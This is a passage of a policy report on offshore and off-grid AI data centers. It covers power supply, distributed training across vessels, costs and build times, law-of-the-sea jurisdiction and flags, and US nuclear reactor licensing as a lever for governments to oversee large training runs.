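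Engineers can smooth swings in power demand in several ways. Colossus 2 uses Tesla batteries to smooth its peaks, according to 24.KG's *Компания Маска первая в мире преодолела порог в 1 гигаватт вычислений*. *EasyRider* proposes a power supply for each rack that spreads an 80% drop over tens of seconds. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) reports that software on a large training cluster removed the pulses completely by giving idle chips dummy calculations, which wasted some electricity.

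The batteries don't have to store much. Covering a 600-megawatt dip for ten seconds takes less than 2 megawatt-hours, although the electronics must handle the full 600 megawatts. Reactors would need more storage. At the 10% a minute that ABS gives for modern small reactors, they would take six minutes to follow a 60% drop, and batteries would meanwhile have to absorb about 33 megawatt-hours, still a tiny amount compared with the 79 gigawatt-hours for a calm spell. Power swings make an isolated site more expensive and harder to design, but they don't rule it out.

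### Joining small sites together

A developer who can't get a gigawatt in one place might train across many smaller sites. Companies already do this on land. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* cites OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as a run that one company coordinated across many sites. According to Epoch AI, in May 2025 Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. Training across eleven barges moored side by side would be easier, since short optical fibers could link them.

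Wave-powered vessels have only satellite links. If 5,500 of them used DiLoCo, the low-communication method, to train a trillion-parameter model, each vessel's changes to the model would total 4,000 gigabits, even at 4 bits per parameter. At one to two gigabits a second in each direction, sending those changes and then receiving the combined result would take about one to two hours. Each vessel could keep computing during much of that time, so the delay might be tolerable. But the fleet would need 5.5 to 11 terabits a second of satellite capacity each way, much of it over one region of ocean.

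The number of vessels is a bigger problem. Models trained with DiLoCo get worse as the work spreads over more sites. Going from one site to eight lowers quality as much as cutting the computation by a factor of 1.5, and Epoch AI extrapolates that 10,000 sites would need six times the computation to match a single site. On the same curve, 5,500 vessels would need about five times as much, so a fleet with a gigawatt of chips would train about as well as a single 200-megawatt site. Nobody has tested the method near that scale, so the real penalty could be much larger or smaller.

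Research in 2026 has eased some of these limits. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) simulated training across two and eight data centers and found that its method needed orders of magnitude less bandwidth than ordinary training. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) lets sites keep slightly different copies of the model instead of waiting for every copy to match, which also makes training more robust to communication failures. That would suit vessels that sometimes lose their satellite link. But these techniques help land sites at least as much. A company that can spread a run over ten sites can look for 100 megawatts in each of ten counties, which is easier than finding that power at sea.

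Reinforcement learning suits scattered machines better, because each machine can generate attempts alone. In Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 run, the scattered machines that generated attempts used four times as much computing as those that updated the model. Developers often let the generating machines use a copy of the model that is two to five updates old. A satellite link could deliver a new copy of INTELLECT-2, which has 32 billion parameters, in a few minutes. A trillion-parameter model would take an hour or two, which might be too long.

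### Cost and construction time

Data center companies offer to build on land for about $12 million per megawatt of computing, according to Epoch AI, or $12 billion for the gigawatt site. The chips cost more than the buildings. Epoch AI (2026) estimates a total of $58 billion, evidently including chips, for Colossus 2 at its full 1,531 megawatts, or about $38 billion per gigawatt.

Sixteen copies of the Akademik Lomonosov would cost nearly $12 billion, based on a 2015 estimate of about $740 million each. That would add almost a third to the total cost. Series production should be cheaper, though prices have risen since 2015.

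By its own figures, Panthalassa would be much cheaper. A fleet of 5,500 vessels at $1 million to $1.5 million each would cost $5.5 billion to $8.3 billion, and fewer would be needed if each generated more than 200 kilowatts. That is less than the price of the buildings on land, even though it includes the power plant. It excludes logistics and maintenance, which could be much of the expense at sea.

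The gap in construction time between land and sea is harder to close. The largest land sites go from empty ground to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI. xAI built the first Colossus in 122 days and installed 200 megawatts of cooling at Colossus 2 within six months, according to Infobae's *El nuevo centro de datos de Elon Musk consume más energía* (2026). The Akademik Lomonosov took 12 years from the start of construction to its first power.

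Atomarine advertises deployment four to five times faster than on land. It seems to be comparing itself with a grid connection, which it says takes four to seven years. But developers on land can start without the grid. *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (Ghosh, Mohammed and Sadi, 2026) describes a campus that starts on gas turbines and batteries after about 24 months and connects to the grid in its fourth or fifth year. To beat that start date by the advertised margin, Atomarine would have to deliver in about five months. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) reports that the largest projects proposed in 2025 were multi-gigawatt campuses on land whose developers intended to build their own off-grid power. Many of those campuses may never open, but a developer who only wants to avoid the grid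 has little reason to go to sea.

### The case for factories

Developers of offshore data centers argue that today's small prototypes are a poor guide to eventual scale, because a factory can quickly build many copies of a working design. Each new campus on land needs its own site, permits and local workforce, while a shipyard can build the same hull repeatedly.

The required build rates are high but not absurd. Building 5,500 Panthalassa vessels in three years would require finishing five a day. During the Second World War, American yards built more than 2,700 Liberty cargo ships, each far bigger, in about four years. Atomarine's promise of 1.5 gigawatts a year would require 15 to 20 barges annually, which the world's big shipbuilders could probably build if someone paid for them.

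But mass production comes after a design has worked, and none of these designs has yet run for years with a full load of chips. A government also bought every Liberty ship. Even if Panthalassa's first pilots do well, the larger vessels aren't due until 2027 or 2028, so a gigawatt of them before the early 2030s looks unlikely.

### Inference, mid-size training and frontier training

Inference doesn't need a gigawatt in one place. Fifty vessels of 200 kilowatts each could together run a useful 10-megawatt service, and each new vessel could earn money as soon as it had a satellite link. The market is large. According to Epoch AI, AI's power use currently divides about equally between training, experiments and inference. If the vessels survive at sea, tens of megawatts of inference by 2030 seems plausible.

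One or two 100-megawatt barges with a fiber link could power mid-size training, supplying as much power as the largest runs of 2025 used. The energy efficiency of leading AI chips improves by about 40% a year, so an operator who replaced the chips after three years would get about 2.7 times the computing from the same power. A government worried about capable models at sea should therefore watch for a single large barge as well as a fleet. At first, such a barge would most likely burn gas and sit close to a coast.

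Frontier training at sea looks out of reach this decade. A run of 4 to 16 gigawatts would need 44 to 176 100-megawatt barges. A smaller site can't make up the difference by running longer, because the work of a 100-day run at 1 gigawatt would take almost three years at 100 megawatts, and newer models would have surpassed the result by then. If anyone builds a gigawatt site offshore, it will probably consist of about a dozen gas-fired barges moored together, with a fiber cable to land and fuel delivered by tanker every two or three weeks.

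## Whose law applies to a floating power plant or data center

Which country's law applies to a floating power plant or data center depends on where it is and whether it counts as a vessel or an installation. For example, a dozen gas-fired barges moored together would be under one country's law in a harbor and might be under another's 250 miles out. Most of the rules come from the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. The United States never joined the convention but accepts most of the relevant provisions as customary law, which binds states even without a treaty.

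### From the harbor to the high seas

A country's internal waters are its ports and other waters landward of its coastal baseline. In these waters and in its territorial sea, the country can refuse a floating data center, inspect it or order it to leave. Foreign ships have a right of innocent passage through the territorial sea, but under Article 18 they generally have to keep moving, so a barge that anchors to run servers can't rely on that right. In *Floating Nuclear Power Plants*, Raza, Iftakhar and colleagues interpret Articles 22 and 23 as covering floating reactors. On that reading, a passing reactor barge would have to carry special documents, and the coastal state could confine it to particular sea lanes.

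In the EEZ, the coastal state's powers depend on what a structure is and does. Article 56 gives the state rights over natural resources and energy production, along with jurisdiction over installations. Under Article 60, only the coastal state can authorize an installation built for an economic purpose. Its officials can enforce safety, customs and immigration laws on board, declare a safety zone of up to 500 meters and have the installation removed once it is no longer used. A foreign vessel has freedom of navigation under Article 58, and the coastal state can't demand a permit just because the vessel carries AI chips.

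In law, the continental shelf is an area of seabed that usually extends at least 200 nautical miles from the coast, and in some places much farther. Article 80 applies the rules of Article 60 to installations on the shelf. Article 80 matters most beyond 200 miles, where the water belongs to no state but a coastal state may still control the seabed. An oil platform there clearly needs that state's consent, but it is less clear whether a data center does if it uses the seabed only for anchoring.

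On the high seas, Article 87 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea leaves every state free to navigate and to build installations that international law permits. A ship there is under the exclusive jurisdiction of its flag state (Article 92), though other states may board it on a few grounds. Only the flag state can routinely inspect the ship or order it home. The convention has no equivalent rule for an installation without a flag. Jurisdiction over it would presumably belong to the state whose nationals built or run it.

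### Vessel or installation

The convention uses "ship" and "vessel" interchangeably and defines neither. Other laws define the terms for their own purposes. MARPOL, the pollution treaty, counts floating platforms as ships. SOLAS, the main treaty on ship safety, mostly leaves out ships without mechanical propulsion, such as a barge under tow.

American law defines a vessel as any craft "capable of being used" for transport on water. But in *Lozman v. City of Riviera Beach* (2013), the Supreme Court held that a floating home wasn't a vessel, even though tugs had towed it several times. The Court reasoned that a reasonable observer wouldn't think the home was designed to carry people or things over water. A data center barge that spends ten years at a quay looks more like that home than like a cargo ship.

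Russia treats its floating reactors as ships. The Akademik Lomonosov has a license from the nuclear regulator and certificates from the maritime regulator, and it is on Russia's international ship register. This causes little conflict over jurisdiction at Pevek, where the plant is moored, because Russia is both the flag state and the coastal state. If Rosatom moored a Russian-flagged plant in Indonesia, Russia and Indonesia could both claim to regulate it.

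Fialkoff (2026), in *Floating Nuclear Power Plants, Nonproliferation Norms, and the Law of the Sea*, proposes a way to decide whose law applies to a floating reactor in the exclusive economic zone (EEZ). He starts from oil rigs, which often fly a flag but which some lawyers treat as installations once fixed in place. He then cites a group of nuclear liability experts, convened by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), that concluded in 2018 that a floating reactor is a nuclear installation when it is anchored to the seabed or shore and connected to shore by power lines. Fialkoff infers that a fixed reactor in the EEZ is an installation whatever its registration, so the coastal state's nuclear rules apply. A reactor that isn't fixed remains the flag state's responsibility, provided it counts as a vessel.

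This would give regulatory responsibility to the country that would suffer most from an accident. It would also help settle whose safeguards agreement covers the fuel. Fialkoff is wary of bilateral agreements that would leave these duties with the supplier's government, because a host state could use such agreements to escape its own obligations.

The argument fits a reactor that powers a town better than one that powers servers on its own deck. A barge with servers aboard might send only data ashore, in which case it would fail the power-line part of the experts' test. The experts wrote that test for liability, not for the law of the sea. It is also unclear what "fixed" means for a hull that holds its position with thrusters.

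American agencies regulated drilling on the Deepwater Horizon, the rig that exploded in the US exclusive economic zone in 2010, but the rig was registered in the Marshall Islands, which was responsible for its safety as a vessel. The Marshall Islands had left the inspections to classification societies, and US Coast Guard investigators later criticized it for that. A floating data center could easily end up with the same division of responsibility.

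An earlier article, Fialkoff's *The Floating Chameleon*, suggests that a floating reactor may be both a facility and a vessel, because the security measures it needs change between transport and use. That seems closer to how regulators would treat one, though it leaves open exactly when the change happens.

### A barge, a wind platform and a wave-powered vessel

Seatrium's 30-megawatt barge would sit at a jetty, where the host country's law applies in full and without serious dispute. If the barge flew a foreign flag, the flag state would still have duties for its technical condition under Article 94, but it couldn't overrule the host. Classification would matter mainly within domestic law, for instance in deciding whether building inspectors or the coast guard check the wiring. Unlike a building, the barge can be towed away, so a government that wanted to stop it might have to detain it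 first.

A coastal state has two grounds for controlling an Aikido wind platform in its EEZ, because the platform produces energy from wind (Article 56) and is an installation with an economic purpose (Article 60). Article 80 may also apply because of the platform's moorings. The state's authority over the servers is less certain, since answering chatbot requests doesn't exploit the sea and so may not fall under Article 56's energy clause. Article 60 probably covers them, because it applies to installations for "other economic purposes". A government would still need a domestic law allowing it to attach computing conditions to an offshore wind lease.

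The hardest case is Panthalassa's vessel, which has no anchor and moves under wave power. On the high seas, its flag state would have jurisdiction over it. In an EEZ, Articles 56 and 58 conflict. The coastal state would have a good claim even if the machine were a ship, because Panthalassa's vessels would circle in one region and sell what the energy produces. That looks much more like the activity Article 56 reserves for the coastal state than like navigation. The company could claim freedom of navigation under Article 58 and point out that a sailing ship also takes energy from the wind without permission, but a sailing ship uses that energy to travel.

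The Foundation for American Innovation's *Compute on the High Seas* (2026) describes vessels working "hundreds of miles from any coast". An exclusive economic zone (EEZ) extends about 230 statute miles from the coast, so some of those vessels could still be inside one. A fleet that followed the best waves might cross the boundary repeatedly.

### Getting a flag

Article 91 lets each state set its own conditions for registering ships. Registries usually ask for proof of ownership, a tonnage measurement, safety certificates and a fee. The US registry also requires American ownership. Many others accept foreign owners who set up a local company or appoint an agent.

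The convention requires a "genuine link" between ship and flag but doesn't define it. In *M/V Saiga (No. 2)* (1999), the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that other states can't refuse to recognize a registration because the link is weak. Flags of convenience are therefore lawful and common. Liberia has the largest fleet by tonnage, followed by the Marshall Islands and Panama, according to PortNews' *Marshall Islands overtakes Panama to become No 2 ship registry by tonnage* (2026). International Registries, a private company, provides administrative and technical support for the Marshall Islands registry.

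Under Article 94, the flag state must have each ship surveyed before registration and at intervals afterward, and ensure it has a qualified master and crew. Another state that suspects neglect can report it to the flag state, which must then investigate. The flag state can strike a ship off its register, as Panama has done with more than 200 vessels since late 2024.

Izmaylov explains that classification societies do most of the technical work of checking, on behalf of flag states, that ships meet international and national rules. Their surveyors check the hull's strength and stability, the machinery and the fire protection. Insurers generally want to see the societies' certificates too. A surveyor would inspect a server room's cooling and wiring but has no reason to ask which model is running there.

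Article 91 lets each state set its own conditions for registering ships, so Liberia could lawfully refuse to register a data center vessel unless its owner reported large training runs. But registries compete for business, and the owner could go to another one. A flag state acting alone would probably lose the vessels without learning much about them. Panama's registered tonnage fell by 12% between the end of 2025 and August 2026. A Panamanian maritime lawyer cited by PortNews blamed the removal of ships, along with competitive pressure and the state-run registry's weakness against privately managed rivals.

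Article 94 assumes a master and crew, so it is also hard to apply to vessels with nobody on board. In May 2026, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted a safety code for autonomous and remotely controlled cargo ships. Under the code, a master is still responsible for the ship but can be on land, according to MarineLink's *IMO Outlines Plans for Binding Rules for Autonomous Ships*. The code is voluntary, and a binding version isn't due to take effect until 2032. It is also doubtful that a drifting data center counts as a cargo ship.

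### The owner's own government

A company that chooses a foreign flag for its vessel can still be subject to the law of its home country. International law allows a state to regulate its own nationals and companies anywhere in the world. The state normally can't send officers onto a foreign ship to enforce those rules, but it can fine the company, freeze its assets or prosecute its directors at home.

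Congress could therefore require American companies to report or license large training runs wherever the chips are, but it would have to make that reach clear. Under *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), American courts otherwise presume that a statute applies only within the United States. A company might put its vessels in a foreign subsidiary, but Congress can write the law to cover that. US sanctions on Iran already bind foreign subsidiaries that American companies own or control.

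Britain used its power over its own subjects against pirate radio stations, which broadcast pop music in the 1960s from ships anchored just outside British waters. A 1967 law made it a crime for British subjects to work on the ships, supply them or buy advertising, and most of the stations soon closed. Radio Caroline kept going with supplies from the Netherlands until an unpaid Dutch contractor towed its ships away in 1968.

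A data center at sea still needs suppliers and customers on land. Panthalassa is especially exposed to its home government because its managers and factory are in the United States. A company from a country with no interest in regulating AI would be much harder to regulate through its home government.

### Does the open ocean avoid permits?

According to the Wall Street Journal story, having no tether or anchor "avoids permitting". TRT Haber's *ABD'de geliştirilen dalga enerjisiyle çalışan yüzer veri merkezi Pasifik Okyanusu'na açılacak* reports a narrower claim by Clay Dumas, the Panthalassa investor, that the project does away with lengthy construction and grid permits. His claim is about right for the vessel itself, because it has no building site and no utility, and no coastal state can require a lease on the high seas.

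Panthalassa will test its pilots near the American coast. Inside the EEZ, the United States has rights over energy from the water, but its main statute on offshore energy, the Outer Continental Shelf Lands Act, covers installations "permanently or temporarily attached to the seabed". A vessel without an anchor seems to fall outside that wording. If Ocean-3 needs no federal energy lease there, it is because Congress tied the requirement to the seabed, and Congress could change it.

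Much of SOLAS may not apply to Ocean-3 either. Most of the treaty covers only ships on international voyages, and a vessel that leaves Washington State and returns there isn't on one. Most of it also exempts ships not "propelled by mechanical means", and it isn't clear whether a hull pushed along by waves meets that description. Cargo ships under 500 gross tonnage, a measure based on enclosed volume, are mostly exempt too. A closed cylinder as long and wide as Ocean-3 would measure about 630, but Ocean-3 is a bulb on a much thinner tube, so it is probably under 500. The SOLAS rules on navigation apply more widely.

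Several requirements remain even far from land:

- A ship needs a flag, because one without a nationality loses most of its protection from boarding.
- The vessels would communicate through SpaceX's Starlink satellites, and international radio rules require a government license for a ship's transmitters.
- The High Seas Treaty, which took effect in January 2026, requires its members to screen activities under their control for environmental harm if the effects could be more than minor or brief.

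The United States had signed the High Seas Treaty but not ratified it, so a vessel flying the American flag would avoid that last requirement. A single 30-kilowatt vessel would probably pass the screening anyway. A fleet of thousands would attract more attention, especially from countries that fish in the same water. Article 87 requires states to use the high seas with due regard for one another. In his 2026 chapter, Fialkoff recalls Marlowe Blake's 1978 argument that floating reactors would fail a similar test of "reasonable use" because they would take up space and their pollution would damage fisheries.

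These requirements are lighter than those for a land site, and none covers AI. The sales pitch is therefore largely correct about construction, but any suggestion that no government has a say is mostly wrong.

### Rewriting the nuclear ship rules

More law would apply if there were a reactor, but much of it is old or doesn't fit. SOLAS has a chapter on nuclear ships, which it defines as ships "provided with a nuclear power plant". The IMO's 1981 safety code, which supplements that chapter, covers only merchant ships that normally use nuclear energy for propulsion. A towed barge with a reactor could therefore be a nuclear ship under SOLAS but fall outside the code, and SOLAS might exclude it anyway because it has no engine.

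The code is also based on an older type of pressurized water reactor, so it wouldn't suit Newcleo's lead-cooled design (IUMI's *Update on the 110th session of the IMO Maritime Safety Committee*). The committee began reviewing it in June 2025. In January 2026, an IMO sub-committee agreed on a work plan for members to adopt a new code and an amended SOLAS chapter in 2030 (MarineLink's *IMO Sub-Committee on Ship Design and Construction Holds 12th Session*). The full committee endorsed the plan in May, Bureau Veritas reports. A group of member states and industry bodies is gathering material and will report in 2027.

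The World Nuclear Transport Institute, an industry body, has proposed extending the code to floating power plants. Fialkoff advises caution in the same chapter, because applying a ship code to a plant might implicitly give it the status of a vessel, which would strengthen the flag state's claim over it and weaken the coastal state's. The 1981 code also has only one provision on security.

The IAEA began a parallel effort, called ATLAS, in August 2026, and the IMO has joined it. ATLAS covers nuclear-powered ships and floating plants, and six expert groups are to work on safety, security, safeguards and regulation, according to PortNews' *IMO joins UN nuclear agency drive to set rules*.

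Classification societies are moving faster than either agency. World Nuclear News' *Lloyd's Register approves new rules for nuclear for maritime* (2026) reports that Lloyd's Register approved rules for nuclear-powered ships and offshore units in November. A designer can now have a floating reactor assessed against those rules, years before governments are due to agree on their own. But loading fuel or starting a reactor still requires a license from a national nuclear regulator, even with a society's certificate.

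## Licensing reactors that would power data centers

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 forbids anyone in the United States to build or run a commercial reactor without a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), however small the reactor and whoever buys the electricity. States cannot waive this requirement, whereas xAI got Mississippi to waive the air permits for its turbines within four days.

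### From drawings to a running reactor

A company that wants a 300-megawatt reactor for an off-grid data center can choose a design that the NRC has already certified or submit a new one. For a new design, the company's engineers have to show how the reactor would behave if a pump failed, a pipe broke or an earthquake struck. The NRC's staff check the analysis with their own calculations.

The company also reports on the site's geology, its flood risk and the number of people nearby. The NRC publishes an environmental impact statement for comment, and neighbors who object can ask for a hearing before a panel of administrative judges.

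Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026) compares the two routes available under the older rules. Under Part 50 of the NRC's regulations, a company first gets a construction permit, often with a partly finished design, and applies for an operating license while it builds. Under Part 52, it gets one combined license for both steps but has to finish much more of the design first. It still can't load fuel until the NRC confirms that the finished plant matches the approved one, and opponents get another limited chance at a hearing.

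The NRC also licenses reactor operators, who must pass a written exam and an operating test. It must approve a security plan that covers armed guards, background checks and protection against cyberattack. Once the plant is running, NRC inspectors work there full-time, with the same access as regular employees. The agency can order a plant to shut down immediately. It did so at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania in March 1987, after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. Neither reactor there ran again until 1989.

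Disconnecting from the grid removes none of these steps, because the license is for the reactor. It also creates a problem, since the NRC's design criteria for water-cooled reactors require two separate lines from the transmission network to power the safety systems when the reactor is off. An off-grid plant has no such lines, so its owner would have to show that the reactor stays safe without them. Some newer designs should make that easier. For example, the 300-megawatt BWRX-300 uses natural circulation, gravity and stored water for some of its cooling, according to TechRadar's *US approves first data center-specific small nuclear reactor*.

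### Faster approval since 2024

The ADVANCE Act of 2024 cut fees for companies seeking approval of advanced reactors and required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement to say that regulation shouldn't unnecessarily limit nuclear power or its benefits. In May 2025, President Trump signed four executive orders on nuclear power. One, Executive Order 14300, gave the NRC 18 months to decide on each application for a new reactor and ordered it to revise all its regulations.

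| Change | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| ADVANCE Act | In force |
| 18-month deadline for decisions | In force by executive order |
| Part 53, for advanced reactors | In force |
| Part 57, for microreactors | Proposed in May, still not final in October |
| Use of Energy and Defense Department authorizations | Final rule in October, guidance in November |
| Shorter public hearings | Apply to cases that begin on or after December 3 |
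| Smaller role for the safety advisory committee | Due in February 2027, barring serious objections |
| General rewrite of the reactor rules | Proposed in mid-2026 |

The order called for final versions of all the new rules by November 2026. The largest piece, a 553-page proposal, seems to have missed that deadline. Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, describes the proposal as perhaps the most consequential in a generation.

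Part 53, the NRC's new reactor licensing rule, took effect on April 29, according to American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule* (2026). Companies can still use the older rules, Parts 50 and 52, but those assume a large water-cooled reactor, so a company with any other kind has to ask for exemptions. Part 53 sets general safety standards and lets the company choose how to meet them. Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026) reports that an NRC official expected the rule to bring design approvals in 18 months or less and to cut the cost of an application by half or more.

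Part 57 would matter more to small, remote data centers. A company could request one construction permit and many operating licenses for reactors of essentially the same design, at specific sites or anywhere in a designated region (Beveridge & Diamond's *Rightsizing Regulation To Usher In Next-Generation Nuclear*). The NRC could issue an operating license within six months to a year of accepting an application (E&E News' *NRC proposed rule aims for speedier microreactor licensing*).

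The newsletter writer genathekernel (2026) explains in *NRC Part 57* that a factory could fuel a reactor and ship it ready to run. One licensed operator could then control a whole fleet remotely, with nobody on site. A regulator would have fewer people to question and fewer documents to read at each site, though the remote control room would be an obvious place to inspect.

The NRC has shown that it can meet the 18-month deadline, approving construction of a BWRX-300 at the Tennessee Valley Authority's Clinch River site after 14 months. It is less certain that the agency can keep doing so with fewer staff. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that it had lost its most senior and experienced people, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*. Opponents will also have less time, since the NRC expects its new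 procedures to finish most contested hearings in about 11 to 13.5 months, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that the NRC's independent committee of safety experts will concentrate on "novel or noteworthy" issues.

### Approval from another department

A second order from May 2025 created a program that lets companies test reactors with Energy Department authorization instead of an NRC license. Developers pay their own costs and go through five stages, from a partnership agreement to a readiness review. By early August, five reactors in the department's pilot programs had reached criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, according to Freedom Bunker's *Seven Down, Three To Go* (2026). These were physics tests, and the developers had not yet shown that their reactors could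 sustain power output.

Last Energy wants to place clusters of 20-megawatt reactors near AI data centers. In October, the Department of Energy approved the safety analysis for its pilot reactor in Texas, which left only the readiness review before startup (The Vanguard USA's *Last Energy’s Texas pilot reactor clears DOE safety analysis* (2026)). Last Energy would still need an NRC license for a commercial plant in the United States.

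The pilot could make that license easier to get. Under a rule the NRC finalized in October, a company can cite an earlier Energy or Defense Department authorization as evidence that its design is safe, as long as it accounts for differences in the design, site and hazards. Opponents, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, worried about losing independent civilian oversight, partly because the departments might classify some of the data. The NRC replied that it would still review every application independently. But Executive Order 14300 directed it to look only at new risks, not those either department had already addressed. It will be hard to tell how independent the reviews are until the NRC has decided a few cases.

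Reactors that the two departments commission for their own use don't need an NRC license. In August, the Army awarded up to $2.2 billion to five companies to build and run microreactors at military bases, according to ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*. Another of the May 2025 orders directed the Energy Department to approve privately funded reactors on its own land to power AI infrastructure, among other uses. No court has ruled on whether the department's approval lets a private company run commercial servers on a reactor without an NRC license.

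### Three projects for data centers

Fermi America's Project Matador, near Amarillo, Texas, is the closest thing to an off-grid nuclear data center in the NRC's files. Fermi has applied for a combined license for four large Westinghouse AP1000 reactors with a total capacity of more than 4 gigawatts. The campus would use the electricity directly, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC draft review favors Fermi America’s Texas AP1000 license* (2026). It would run on a private grid, though that doesn't rule out a utility connection for backup.

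In October, the NRC published *Project Matador Nuclear Units 1-4; Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (2026) for comment. Fermi prepared the statement itself under NRC supervision, the first applicant to do so in a pilot meant to save time. The draft recommends granting the license if the project passes the safety review. That review is unfinished because Fermi withdrew the site-specific part of its application, which it planned to refile by December 31 (Freedom Bunker's *NRC Backs Fermi’s Four Texas Reactors* (2026)). Fermi wants its first reactor running by 2032 and is installing gas turbines in the meantime.

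Blue Energy has applied to build BWRX-300 reactors in Texas that would also supply data centers directly, TechRadar reports. The Clinch River reactor belongs to the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public utility that serves a whole region, although TechRadar's headline calls the reactor "data center-specific" too. The utility needs a second license before it can load fuel there.

Amazon has the right to buy power from the first 320 megawatts of Cascade, a plant that Energy Northwest, a public power agency, plans near Richland, Washington. Cascade could eventually have 12 Xe-100 reactors with a total capacity of 960 megawatts. It would presumably feed the regional grid. Energy Northwest had not applied for an NRC permit by the end of November, according to Voltgrid News' *Energy Northwest Cascade SMR* (2026).

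X-energy, which designed the Xe-100, is further along at a chemical plant in Texas, where the NRC has approved construction of four units. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists objected that the agency was "pushing consideration of critical safety questions to a later date" (Udinmwen, 2026, *US regulators authorize four modular reactors at an industrial site*). The two-step process allows this delay, and the NRC can still refuse an operating license, but by then the company will have spent most of the money.

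### Reactors on barges

Offshore Power Systems applied for a manufacturing license in 1973 and received it in 1982. It is the only such license the NRC has granted for a floating plant. A utility would still have needed separate permission for its site and for operation, including another environmental review, before it could run one of the plants.

Putting a reactor on water also changed the safety case. A core that melted through a barge would release radioactive material directly into the sea, whereas soil and rock would slow its spread on land. The NRC made Offshore Power Systems replace the concrete under the reactor with magnesium oxide or a similar material that would resist the molten core for longer.

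Other rules written for reactors on land would also need some adapting for barges. A reactor's owner must control the area immediately around the reactor and be able to remove people from it. A waterway may cross that area if someone can stop the traffic in an emergency, so a barge's owner would probably need an agreement with the Coast Guard. The studies of earthquakes, floods and evacuation apply to one location, so a barge that moved would need new ones. Part 57 would let the NRC skip the environmental impact statement for some reactors, but only if they don't use surface water or groundwater for cooling, which seems to exclude a barge cooled by the sea.

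It is also unclear how far offshore the NRC's authority extends. Fialkoff cites a 1974 study by Oak Ridge National Laboratory and the University of California, Los Angeles, which found the law ambiguous more than 12 miles from shore. The Atomic Energy Act requires a license to operate a reactor "within the United States", but it doesn't plainly cover one moored 50 miles from the coast.

State law also matters nearer to land. States can't set their own radiation safety standards, but they can refuse a reactor for other reasons. California's 1976 law blocks new nuclear plants until the federal government has approved a way to dispose of their waste permanently. The Supreme Court upheld the law in *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), accepting that the state was worried about cost.

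The chief executive of the Port of Long Beach told Blum that Bluecore's reactor barges can't go ahead without state and federal approval. California's energy statute defines thermal power plants to include floating ones, but only those of 50 megawatts or more, so it might not cover a single 10-megawatt barge. Mooring the barges miles offshore could put the reactors beyond state waters, but their power cable would still have to cross those waters unless the servers were on the barges too.

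### When one country builds the plant and another hosts it

For a reactor on land, the host country's regulator normally issues the license, even if a foreign company designs, owns and runs the plant. A floating plant also needs maritime approval, so the Akademik Lomonosov has approvals from both Rostekhnadzor, Russia's nuclear regulator, and Rosmorrechflot, its maritime agency. For its data center barge, ABS similarly assumes that a nuclear regulator such as the NRC would license the reactors and ABS would class the hull.

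If Rosatom moored a barge in Indonesia, the maritime certificates would presumably stay valid under the Russian flag, but Indonesia would have good reason to require its own nuclear license. A host with little nuclear experience would have to rely heavily on the review by Rostekhnadzor, Russia's nuclear regulator. The host could legally refuse the plant, but most of the knowledge needed to make that decision well would be in Russia.

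International law does little to settle the matter. The Convention on Nuclear Safety covers only land-based plants. The International Atomic Energy Agency's transport rules are written for nuclear material in certified packages, and a reactor that has already run during testing doesn't fit those rules. Fialkoff describes a possible workaround, called a special arrangement, but every country whose waters the barge crossed would have to approve it, so any of them could block a delivery that both the supplier and the host wanted.

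### Could the NRC attach a condition about computing?

A reactor license has clear advantages over gas turbine permits as a way for government to control off-grid computing. A company can't seek out a state with looser rules, though it can seek out a country with them. Its application reveals the plant's owner, location and size, usually years before the plant starts running. The NRC can also stop a running reactor within hours.

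The NRC can shut down only the reactor, so if Fermi keeps its gas turbines, much of the campus could continue computing. A long licensing review might also have given lawmakers time to write AI rules, as a slow queue for a grid connection can, but the new deadlines shorten the review.

The NRC could lawfully impose some conditions that affect the servers. It could require batteries and limit how fast the load may change, to protect an isolated reactor from the power swings of training. It could also require separate computer networks for the reactor and the data hall, and ask for records of the load, which would partly show when large training runs took place.

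The NRC would find it much harder to defend a condition requiring the company to report its training runs or submit its models for testing. The Atomic Energy Act lets the NRC protect public health and safety and the "common defense and security". A government lawyer could argue that a model able to carry out serious cyberattacks threatens both. But in *Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1968), a federal appeals court read the security phrase as mainly about nuclear material, such as keeping it from thieves and disloyal people. The next year, in *New Hampshire v. Atomic Energy Commission*, another court held that the NRC's predecessor couldn't consider the warm water a reactor would release into a river, because the Act dealt with radiation.

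Congress soon changed that result with a new environmental law, but it hasn't done anything similar for AI. What a customer computes with the electricity is also further from the Act's purpose than the reactor's own waste heat is. A company could also cite the ADVANCE Act's instruction not to limit nuclear power unnecessarily. As a narrow exception, if Congress declares war or a national emergency, the NRC may suspend any license when it judges the suspension necessary for the common defense.

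Congress could add AI to the grounds for granting or suspending a reactor license. Even without that change, nuclear law probably wouldn't stop a state from refusing a reactor because of the data center it would power, since the 1983 decision bars states only from regulating nuclear safety. Other federal laws might still prevent a state from doing so.

The Energy Department and the Army may have the most freedom to impose conditions on AI. On their own land, they are the landlord and often the customer, so they can put terms about computing into a lease or contract. Critics consider this route, which avoids the NRC, weaker on nuclear safety, but it could be the easiest one to use if an administration wanted to impose such conditions.

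## Uranium enrichment and reactor fuel supply

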